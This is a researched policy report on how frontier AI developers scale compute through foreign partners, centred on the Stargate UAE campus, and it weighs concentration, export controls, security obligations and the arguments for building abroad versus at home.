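# AI Scaling Plans and the Risks of Concentrating Capability: Partners, Security, Export Controls and Accountability

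## What an AI scaling plan is, who takes part in it, and how to tell whether it reflects a risk

An AI scaling plan sets out how a developer will obtain much more computing power, including the sites, suppliers, financing and timetable. The largest plans belong to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). These companies are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest capability of the time. The biggest data centres now cost tens of billions of dollars each, and most developers cannot pay for, power and equip them alone. They therefore bring in chip makers, cloud companies, investors and governments, which come to hold part of the infrastructure that the most capable AI depends on.

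Critics of this arrangement worry that a thief could copy a model from a partner's building, an enemy state could bomb the site, or a buyer could pass restricted chips to someone the US government never approved. They also worry that an investor or host government could gain influence over a developer's safety decisions, and that a handful of companies could end up with capabilities that nobody else can match or check. Whether developers take these risks seriously in their scaling plans is partly a question of fact, starting with what the money buys.

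### Compute, training and model weights

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. A model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, which are random before training. The training software has the model predict what comes next in a stretch of text, checks the prediction, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After a vast number of these adjustments, the developer has a file of weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model without paying for the training.

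Running a finished model, called inference, takes little compute per answer but a great deal in total. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, OpenAI has around one billion users and divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving them and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of new models.

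A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments in the training data. Doubling both the weights and the data therefore takes four times the compute. Developers pay for more compute because prediction errors have fallen fairly smoothly as compute rose, and better prediction has brought better performance at tasks people care about. But each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying compute rather than adding a fixed amount. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that compute for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, or more than a thousandfold every five years.

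Capability depends on training data as well as compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes how OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, thanks to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. So a company's share of the world's compute is only a rough guide to its share of the world's capability.

Electrical power is given below in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Computing capacity is given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would together perform the same number of simple operations per second. Some power figures count only the computing hardware ("IT power"), while others include cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50 per cent.

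Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, which is much of the reason that scaling plans consist of a few enormous campuses. These campuses need a great deal of land and power in one place, and they are conspicuous targets. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Stargate UAE

A project in Abu Dhabi is a useful running example because it involves every kind of partner. Press reports often confuse the whole project with its first phase, but The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) distinguishes them. The whole project is the UAE-US AI Campus, which is planned to have up to 5 GW of data centres on about 26 square kilometres. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that the Abu Dhabi company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco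 and SoftBank. The rest of the campus is still only planned, and the Emirati authorities have been revising those plans since Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres in March 2026.

At full load, the first phase alone would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres use today. The full campus would increase the country's total electricity consumption by a quarter.

The partners promised the first 200 MW for 2026. In February the contractor ALEC reported that the structures were up and that mechanical and electrical work was well under way (Zawya, *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that the first chips had arrived and that the 200 MW would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). A month later officials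 were speaking of a first phase of 500 MW by the end of the year (Zawya, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026), which does not fit the other figures. By late October The National found it unclear how far the work had got. On 26 November Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, still described the campus as planned. Neither G42 nor its partners appear to have announced an opening by then, so the safest reading is that the 200 MW is close to completion, with about a month left in the year it was due.

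Reports disagree on the cost. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times, gives $30 billion for the 1 GW cluster. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives "more than $30 billion" for the whole 5 GW project, up from a forecast of about $20 billion in spring 2025. Neither article specifies whether its figure includes chips, which are normally the largest item.

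For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW of IT power, with 302,400 Nvidia B300 chips and an estimated cost of $31.2 billion. The estimate rose by $7.8 billion when the last 100,800 chips were installed, so it presumably includes the cost of chips. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or very roughly $27–32 billion per gigawatt of total power, including cooling and overheads. Thirty billion dollars is therefore a plausible price for 1 GW in Abu Dhabi with its chips, but far too little to equip 5 GW. The minister was probably quoting the price of the first phase, or of buildings without hardware. This inference rests on an American site, and no public breakdown confirms it.

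### The five kinds of partner

Chip suppliers come first because the rest of a scaling plan depends on their chips. By Stanford HAI's count, Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading chip. Suppliers gain sales, and in a case like Abu Dhabi they also gain a market that they can serve only with the US government's permission.

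A cloud provider buys chips, installs them and rents them to AI developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main providers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. The largest providers also sell access to the developers' models through their own platforms. Some providers compete with the developers they rent to. Google, for example, trains its own models while renting chips to Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

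Investors supply money in exchange for shares or, if they lend it, claims on the buildings and chips. Gulf state funds are important investors. EnterpriseAM reports that MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Qatar's QIA has also invested in Anthropic. The size of the Gulf stakes in Anthropic is hard to determine because no Gulf investor holds 5 per cent of the company, the level at which its stock-market filing would have to disclose the stake.

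A host government can offer land, electricity, permits and, above all, speed. In the United States, projects totalling about 2,300 GW are waiting for a connection to the grid. In the UAE, according to The National, state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. Two of them are building a 1 GW gas-fired plant for data centres, and another pair has financed a $6.1 billion solar and battery project to deliver a further gigawatt around the clock from 2027. In return, the UAE obtained access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology. For that access, it also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

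The American government takes part in the Abu Dhabi plan because it decides who may receive the chips. For now, a July 2026 rule lets G42 buy them without an export licence.

Large state customers are the last kind of participant. According to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026), the state oil company ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced a multi-year partnership on 2 November 2026 to use OpenAI's software in planning oil production, logistics and sales. Abu Dhabi investment bodies signed further agreements with OpenAI covering financial analysis and public administration. These deals give the developer years of reliable revenue and the state early and deep use of the models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models.

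These categories are hard to separate in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The same state hosts the site, leads the construction, invests in the developer and buys the product. That could make the partnership steadier, because Abu Dhabi would lose in all four roles if it went wrong. But OpenAI would also find it harder to challenge its host over security, because the host is also a customer and an investor.

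### Who owns the chips, who rents them, and who controls the best models

People who argue about concentration often confuse three measures: who owns the chips, who rents them, and who controls the best models. These can be different companies.

Among the measures that can be counted, ownership of AI compute shows the most concentration. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

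Use looks different. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of what five developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
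| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

All five together probably had less than half of the world's compute, and OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of what was in operation. The rest went to advertising systems, smaller developers, openly available models and other uses. People who say that a few AI developers already hold most of the world's compute are confusing the developers with the companies that rent compute to them.

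This could change quickly. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. The example is an illustration rather than a forecast, and the two companies would probably hit limits on chip production first.

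There is no comparable percentage for control of the best models, meaning the power to decide who may use a model and on what terms. In practice, whoever holds the weights and keeps them private has that control. Compute is a poor predictor of it. Google owned roughly five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, far more than OpenAI rented, but it is unclear whether Google DeepMind had more to work with than OpenAI did. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 and now rents it to a competitor. Where a developer publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does in China, nobody controls the model in this sense. In Abu Dhabi, the three measures point to different companies by design. G42 is building the site, American companies are helping to operate it, and OpenAI decides what its models may do there.

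Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher estimate for China, about an eighth with a wide margin of error, because it also counts chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent remotely. Epoch AI's May 2025 count gave China 15 per cent but covered only large clusters, so the lower figure now is weak evidence of a decline.

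The largest single sites are all American. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) has these at the top in November 2026, by IT power:

- New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW
- Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 946 MW
- Stargate Abilene, at 824 MW

For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing capacity because its chips do more computation per watt. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

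At 1 GW, Stargate UAE would be as large as the biggest data centre running today. The full 5 GW campus would be more than twice the size of any site Epoch AI expects to be finished, and would equal between a quarter and a third of the combined capacity of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers only about 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, and the database leans towards the United States, so a large site elsewhere could be missing from this comparison.

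Industry spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, and that spending now takes up most of their operating profits. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. Its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and it forecasts internally that this will reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027.

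Supply is growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep quadrupling, they will need either a larger share of the chips sold or a larger industry. Epoch AI estimates that once they can't increase their share any further, the industry's spending would have to more than double every year. A developer in that position has strong reasons to accept any partner with spare power and money, even on unfavorable terms.

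### How to tell whether a plan reflects a risk

Companies describe nearly every data centre as secure and nearly every partner as trusted, so these descriptions are of little help in judging risk. The rest of this report uses four questions instead. They are deliberately rough and do not come from a published framework.

1. Does the plan name the risk?
2. Did the risk change a choice of site, partner or size?
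3. Did the plan accept a cost for it?
4. Can anyone outside enforce it?

Naming a risk means stating who might do what to which asset. When Reuters asked G42 about changes to the campus, the company named no risk and said the details were under continuous review in line with "security, resilience and operational standards". Al Otaiba came closer in May, when he said that the UAE was reviewing its data centres and would close the gaps that the attacks had exposed.

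Changes in a developer's decisions are better evidence that it is responding to a risk than its statements are, but they are easy to misread. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, which might reflect worry about foreign sites or just that the buyers are American. Good evidence is a change that followed a warning, or an option that the developer can be shown to have rejected because of the risk. The timing of a change matters as well. The Emirati redesign began after missiles had landed, and the first phase is staying at its original site.

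What a developer gives up for a precaution shows how heavily it weighed the risk against its other goals. It may give up money, time or customers, or accept slower training, as when it splits a cluster across several sites. A precaution that requires no sacrifice may be something the company wanted anyway. The UAE made a real sacrifice when it promised to cut AI ties with China, but Washington demanded that promise and the developer gave up nothing.

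A company's promise is a commitment, rather than an intention, when someone outside the company can enforce it. A regulator can revoke an export licence and a court can enforce a contract, but a company can rewrite its own safety policy. However, the outside enforcer is often also a partner. The US government can cut off chips to Abu Dhabi, but it is less clear that it would, because its president presented the campus there as an achievement of his visit.

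These questions may make a plan look worse than it is, because companies keep some security measures secret for good reason. Silence should count as missing evidence, not proof of neglect. Secrecy explains less when the second question is asked about concentration itself. The answer would be yes only if a developer had built less than it could have, or let someone else have the capacity, because it judged its own share of capability too large. Every developer in the table has commercial reasons to do the opposite.

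## The case for building fast with many partner countries

Foreign partners offer electricity and money. OpenAI, the US government and Nvidia argue that building AI infrastructure with friendly countries also makes the United States safer, because those countries will otherwise get it from China. If they are right, moving too slowly is a security risk, and a developer that built only at home would neglect that risk.

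OpenAI began acting on this view in May 2025 with OpenAI for Countries, an offer to help governments build data centres in their own countries. OpenAI (2025) also promised a version of ChatGPT adapted to each country's language and public services, and a jointly funded programme for local start-ups. In return, the partner country invests in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued in Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) that the world will have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Stargate plans to sell ‘democratic AI’ to the world* criticised the plan for offering few details and too much rhetoric.

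The US government makes its version of this case without favouring one developer. Under an executive order, the Commerce Department promotes packages of American AI that cover everything from chips to finished applications. William Kimmitt, who heads the department's International Trade Administration, wants the world's next AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values". The department now calls this the American SI Exports Program, using the administration's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence".

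Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument. The argument's best-known advocate, Jensen Huang, ran the company until he resigned on 12 November 2026, as ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reports. He argues that programmers write software for the chips they can buy, so America should want them to buy American ones.

### The argument and what it assumes

Put together, the case runs like this:

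1. Other countries want AI and will get it from someone.
2. If American companies supply it, those countries come to rely on American chips, software and rules.
3. That reliance gives Washington influence and keeps Chinese suppliers out.
4. Partner countries have energy, land and capital that the United States can't provide quickly enough by itself.
5. Building in more places spreads the benefits of AI.

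Each step in this argument could fail. China can meet the demand only if it has chips to spare. Reliance on American technology lasts only if switching is hard, and it gives Washington influence only if partners believe Washington would cut them off. Foreign sites have to open sooner than American ones would. A data centre spreads benefits only if people in the host country can use it for their own purposes.

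The case for building fast with many partner countries depends mostly on the assumption that partners will rely on the United States much more than it relies on them. Faster building and wider benefits might justify selling chips to almost anyone, but only this assumption explains why putting valuable chips under a foreign government's jurisdiction should make America more secure. If the United States comes to depend just as heavily on a partner, that partner gains influence too.

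OpenAI's offer is also somewhat at odds with its definition of "democratic" AI, which includes preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". The offer sets no condition on how a partner country is governed, and OpenAI's partner in Abu Dhabi belongs to a ruling family. OpenAI could reply that such a country will get AI anyway and had better get it from a company with democratic commitments, but that again depends on whether China can supply it.

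### Whether China could supply the same countries

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the best evidence that it could. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), the company was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt in September 2026 and preparing its Ascend 960 chips for sale in 2027. It already has a large home market. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, claims that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though his figures are the company's own.

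Xu also gave the best evidence against this. He told reporters at Huawei's September conference that the company can't meet demand even in China, so it has no plan for a full expansion abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that Huawei ships only limited volumes to a few countries where demand is particularly strong. Xu's admission is fairly credible because company chairmen rarely tell foreign customers that they have little to sell.

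Huawei's chips are also slower. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware. Training speed is measured in quadrillions of operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI. Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can fetch from its memory each second.

| Chip | Release | Training speed | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | late 2023 | 4 | 4.8 |
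| Nvidia B300 | late 2025 | 10 | 8 |
| Nvidia R200 | late 2026 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 (preliminary) | 7.2 | 38.4 |

Huawei's 2027 chip should train models at half the speed of a chip that Nvidia released in 2023. Huawei compensates by linking many chips together, up to 15,488 in its new Atlas clusters, but this takes a lot of electricity. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a finished model can answer. A government that mainly wants to run models might therefore find Huawei's chips good enough, if it could get them.

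In 2026, a country that Washington turned down generally could not have placed an equivalent order with Huawei, so the argument from Chinese competition is weak as a description of the present. It is better as a forecast, because data centres take years to plan and a country choosing a supplier now might reasonably care what Huawei can deliver in 2029.

The argument is already stronger for models than for chips. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so a country can run a Chinese model on American hardware. The Commerce Department seems aware of this, since it refuses any export package that includes an openly available model from a company based in a "country of concern", a legal category that covers China.

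Washington doesn't seem to expect Huawei to take over every market where the US restricts chip exports. On 16 November 2026, the day Commerce named the first export packages, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule that took effect three days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips might pass from approved buyers to unapproved ones.

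Malaysia is one of the countries Huawei had been exploring. Officials may have feared losing it to Huawei, but they evidently feared leakage to China more. They still allow American companies to bring chips into these five countries without the new licence if the exporter reports the shipments.

### Who depends on whom

Partners depend heavily on the United States. EnterpriseAM traces almost all of the UAE's chip access to Nvidia and finds no rival that matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training. A Gulf buyer that switched to AMD or Qualcomm would need the same approvals from Washington. Much of the software is also American. Even G42's exemption from licensing expires in April 2027 unless the company becomes American or Washington renews it.

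This gives Washington two ways to apply pressure. An American company that runs a cloud service or model remotely can cut off a customer within hours. A ban on further chip sales would take longer to hurt, because chips already in a foreign data centre keep working. But a country without new supplies would soon fall behind, since by the figures above, Nvidia's newest chip trains models more than four times as fast as its best chip of three years earlier.

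American operators make the first kind of pressure easier to apply, and recent deals give them a large role. On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out terms for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Two thirds are for data centres in Qatar that US companies will operate, and the rest for QAI, the national AI company.

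Partner countries' investment also makes the United States dependent on them. In the background to its July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS put Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Abu Dhabi's MGX already holds stakes in American developers, and OpenAI for Countries would add more partner investment because partners invest as part of the deal.

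Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, supports Gulf construction and expects it to survive changes in American politics. He told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and the Gulf. Soliman means this as reassurance, but it weakens the American case, because a threat to cut off the Gulf isn't very believable if Washington would find it too damaging to reverse course.

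Soliman also wants a different outcome from the one American officials want. He describes the goal as growing autonomy "that no single external power can fully gatekeep", with help from open-source models, abundant energy and careful investment. American officials expect to keep control over access. Both sides can support the same campus for now, but one of them is likely to be disappointed over time.

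Energy adds to the partners' bargaining power, though less than the announcements imply. The Middle East has roughly 1 GW of data centre capacity today, with 2.2 GW under construction and another 12 GW planned, according to figures from the property company JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. The whole region is building about as much capacity as Microsoft's Wisconsin site alone should reach in 2028. Soliman sees the Gulf's role as serving regions that data centres in America can't reach, so the Gulf sites would add to American capacity rather than replace it. OpenAI also intends to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in the United States.

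Partner countries therefore rely on American technology far more than the United States relies on theirs, but the financial dependence is much more even. The argument is strongest while Nvidia keeps its lead and American developers can find money elsewhere. Their spending plans make finding that money harder each year.

### Who has joined

OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase. It announced the first, Stargate UAE, in May 2025, and projects in Norway and the United Kingdom later that year. Those announcements don't show which projects were still going ahead in late 2026, and OpenAI's page for the programme doesn't list its members.

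Commerce selects groups of companies for the government's export programme and offers their packages to foreign buyers, so the programme has no member countries. The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026), and approved 33 packages in the first round. Nineteen companies lead these packages, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Washington negotiates its chip deals with Gulf governments separately.

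An approved group gets help from American diplomats, faster review of its export licences and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, is for companies pursuing a single deal. Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil (2026) doubt that such help changes much. They argue in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, leads one of the 33 groups, yet it says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). If many of the packages are like this, the programme helps existing exporters with marketing but does little to keep China out.

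### What partners must promise on security

OpenAI added a short security note to its offer ten days after the launch. In it, OpenAI promises to protect its models with layers of physical and digital security, to approve and monitor everyone with access to them, and to assess each new model before deployment. OpenAI also recognises that some advanced models may be too risky for "certain deployment environments", which would allow it to withhold a model from a partner's site.

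These are all duties for OpenAI. Under the note, a partner country only has to invest in Stargate in the United States. OpenAI mentions insider threats, supply chains and advanced cyber attacks, but it doesn't specify which attackers a site must withstand. It also doesn't say whether a host government may inspect the building, what would happen if that government seized it, or who would defend it in a war. A contract with a particular country might settle these points, but the public offer lists no security obligations for partner governments.

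The export programme likewise places its requirements on sellers. Applicants had to describe their security measures, their system for complying with export controls, and the American or comparable cybersecurity standards they would follow. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) also excludes members, subcontractors and local partners from countries of concern. But applicants did not have to name a buyer, and the call contains no security obligations for buyers. Approval doesn't guarantee an export licence, so the government can still impose conditions on a particular sale.

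Under the Qatar deal, Commerce requires controls on physical and remote access to the chips and checks on who the customers are, and BIS is to monitor compliance. These terms go further than anything OpenAI asks of partner countries in its public offer, and BIS can stop further shipments. But in its announcement, Commerce called the requirements "rigorous" and did not specify what standard a data centre must meet or what breach would make Qatar lose its chips.

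## The case for keeping the most capable AI at home or under strict conditions

The vague terms of the Qatar deal would worry anyone who sees the largest data centres as strategic assets, like weapons plants or oil reserves. On this view, a government should not let the search for cheap, quickly available electricity determine where the biggest clusters are built or who owns them. Some who hold this view want every cluster that trains frontier models to stay in the United States. Others would allow them abroad if Washington limits their size, inspects them and has American companies run them.

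### What both versions assume

Both versions assume that compute is scarce and will largely decide who leads in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips. China would keep pace with the United States if it could buy that many. Otherwise, America and its allies might pull ahead, and their lead might last because AI can help build better AI. Amodei was writing about sales to China, but if he is right, Washington should care about any very large stock of chips abroad.

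Scarcity is a stronger argument against foreign sites when developers are short of chips, because each chip installed in Abu Dhabi is one fewer for sites in Texas. If developers have chips but lack the data center space or power to run them at home, a foreign site adds to total compute and America loses little. Both shortages exist in 2026, so foreign sites probably take some compute from America and add some that would not otherwise exist.

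Another assumption, which is true, is that nobody can recall the chips once they are installed. But a host that seized a cluster would have a powerful asset for perhaps only two or three years before newer chips far outperformed it. A stolen copy of a model's weights would also age, but a thief could take it without anyone noticing.

Finally, a host government has power over the data centres on its territory. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei considers whether an undemocratic government might seize a large one and use the AI inside it. He ranks this well below the danger from China, because most such governments have no frontier developer and could run advanced models but not improve on them. A government that seized a data centre would also lose its supply of new chips.

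A host government seems more likely to bargain than to seize facilities. It can delay a permit, raise the price of electricity or ask for a share of the computing capacity without breaking any contract. Even friendly democracies have this power. Finnish authorities recently halted work on two Google sites because the company had not completed an environmental assessment, according to Punto Informatico's *Tassa alle aziende USA che costruiscono data center all'estero*. Google had felled about 400,000 trees there without permission. Finland was only applying its planning law, but a government that wanted something from Google could use the same power to get it.

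### Keeping frontier clusters at home

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI-focused investment fund, is the best-known early argument for keeping the most capable AI at home. He expected AI to become decisive for military power within a few years, which would make the clusters that train it comparable to the sites of the Manhattan Project. He objected to putting them in Middle Eastern dictatorships because a host with physical access could steal the model weights, or seize the machines when the AI race became tense. Even an unspoken threat of seizure, he argued, would give the host influence over the United States, much as America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil did in the 1970s.

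Aschenbrenner also disagreed with people who said that America lacked the power for large training clusters. He projected that the largest cluster would need about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030, the last equal to more than a fifth of American electricity production. He thought natural gas could supply even 100 GW. By his estimate, this would take about 1,200 new wells in the shale fields around Pennsylvania, which the rigs already working there could drill in under a year. In his view, the real obstacles were permits, regulation and companies' climate commitments.

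His figure for 2026 was very accurate, as the largest site today runs at just over 1 GW. But Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, the largest under construction, should reach less than a quarter of what he projected for 2028. Slower growth makes his policy easier to carry out, because America has to find less power at home. It also weakens his claim that events are moving too fast for ordinary safeguards.

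A harder problem for the domestic version is deciding which clusters it covers. The obvious choice is to keep only training at home, and OpenAI already says that its most advanced infrastructure will stay in America. Such a rule would protect America's lead in developing new models, but it would leave much of the risk that Aschenbrenner described. A developer that serves a model from a foreign site normally has to put the weights there, where they could be stolen. Chips installed to answer users' questions can often train models too. And a government that wanted to use advanced AI for surveillance or cyber attacks would only need to run a finished model.

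### Allowing foreign clusters under conditions

Amodei is more permissive. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he supports building data centres in countries with various kinds of government, particularly when companies from democracies control them, because the extra capacity could help democracies compete with China. He sees little risk in ordinary sites but is cautious about very large ones in countries where the rule of law is weak.

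The Abu Dhabi campus was unusually large. When the US and UAE governments announced it in May 2025, Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, calculated that its planned 5 GW could power up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other AI project announced by then. A cap on AI compute abroad would stop any one host country from holding that much. For example, the Biden administration's short-lived AI Diffusion Rule would have required the big American cloud companies that used its main licensing route to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

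In *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued more broadly that the US government should help American companies build abroad and attach security requirements to what they export. Egan, Heim and several colleagues had earlier explained in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) why it matters who operates the chips. A cloud provider knows who rents its chips and roughly how much computing power they use. It can keep records, check customers' identities and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. If a company sells the chips outright, the government has to rely on the buyer to do all this.

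Each of these conditions reduces a different risk. A cap limits how much a host could seize, and inspections make it harder to pass chips or computing time to a forbidden customer. Nobody can recall the chips, but an American operator can at least shut them down. The host still controls the territory, however. The operator's local staff must obey local law, and the host can always send soldiers to the site or cut the power. The conditions work if the host values its next shipment of chips more than anything it could gain by breaking them. That is probably true of the Gulf states now, but it would be less true in a war, or if China had good chips to offer.

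Ownership also matters, because Washington would depend much more on inspections and the threat to stop supply for the one-third of the Qatar deal's chips that go to the national AI company. The whole deal covers about as many chips as OpenAI's Abilene site has today, so it is a large test of the conditional approach.

### Trump's threat of a "tremendous tax"

On 20 November 2026 President Trump appeared to side with those who want AI kept at home. He told reporters that his government would not allow companies to build data centres in other countries, but then said, "If they do that, they can", and that they would face a "tremendous tax". Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that Trump said he hadn't yet told his own officials. Trump gave no rate or starting date and didn't say which companies would pay.

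Trump didn't give a legal basis for the tax either. The US Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, so he would need a new law or an existing one that delegates the power to him. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) explains that tariffs are a poor fit because they generally apply to imported goods, and a data centre in Finland isn't an import. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2026 that the emergency-powers law Trump had used for tariffs does not authorise them. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Many of them campaigned against data centres, so they have little reason to pass a tax meant to bring more data centres to the US.

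Trump's stated reason was that "China will take all of them". He may have meant that Chinese companies would rent the computing power, which is a real concern. But his Commerce Department had restricted such remote access four days earlier, with a rule aimed at data centres that serve Chinese customers. A tax on every foreign site would be a much less targeted way to do the same thing. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, thought that Trump wanted to prevent a large transfer of technology overseas and compared it with America's reliance on foreign chip factories. But NDTV's *Microsoft Defends Overseas Data Centres After Trump Threatens Penalties* reports that Bessent admitted two days after the announcement that he hadn't discussed it with the president.

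The threat fits some of Trump's earlier statements. When he launched Stargate in January 2025, he said of AI that "we want to keep it in this country", according to the American Presidency Project. In September 2026 he complained about Google's plan to invest €13 billion in Finland, and Finland was the only example he gave on 20 November.

It is much harder to reconcile with what his government has done. Trump helped unveil the Abu Dhabi campus, and his officials exempted G42 from chip licensing and set up a programme to export American AI. Three days after he threatened the tax, the Commerce Department announced the Qatar deal, which relies on American companies operating data centres abroad. Where chips need an export licence, his government can already block a foreign site by refusing one, without asking Congress, but in the Gulf it has been supporting such sites.

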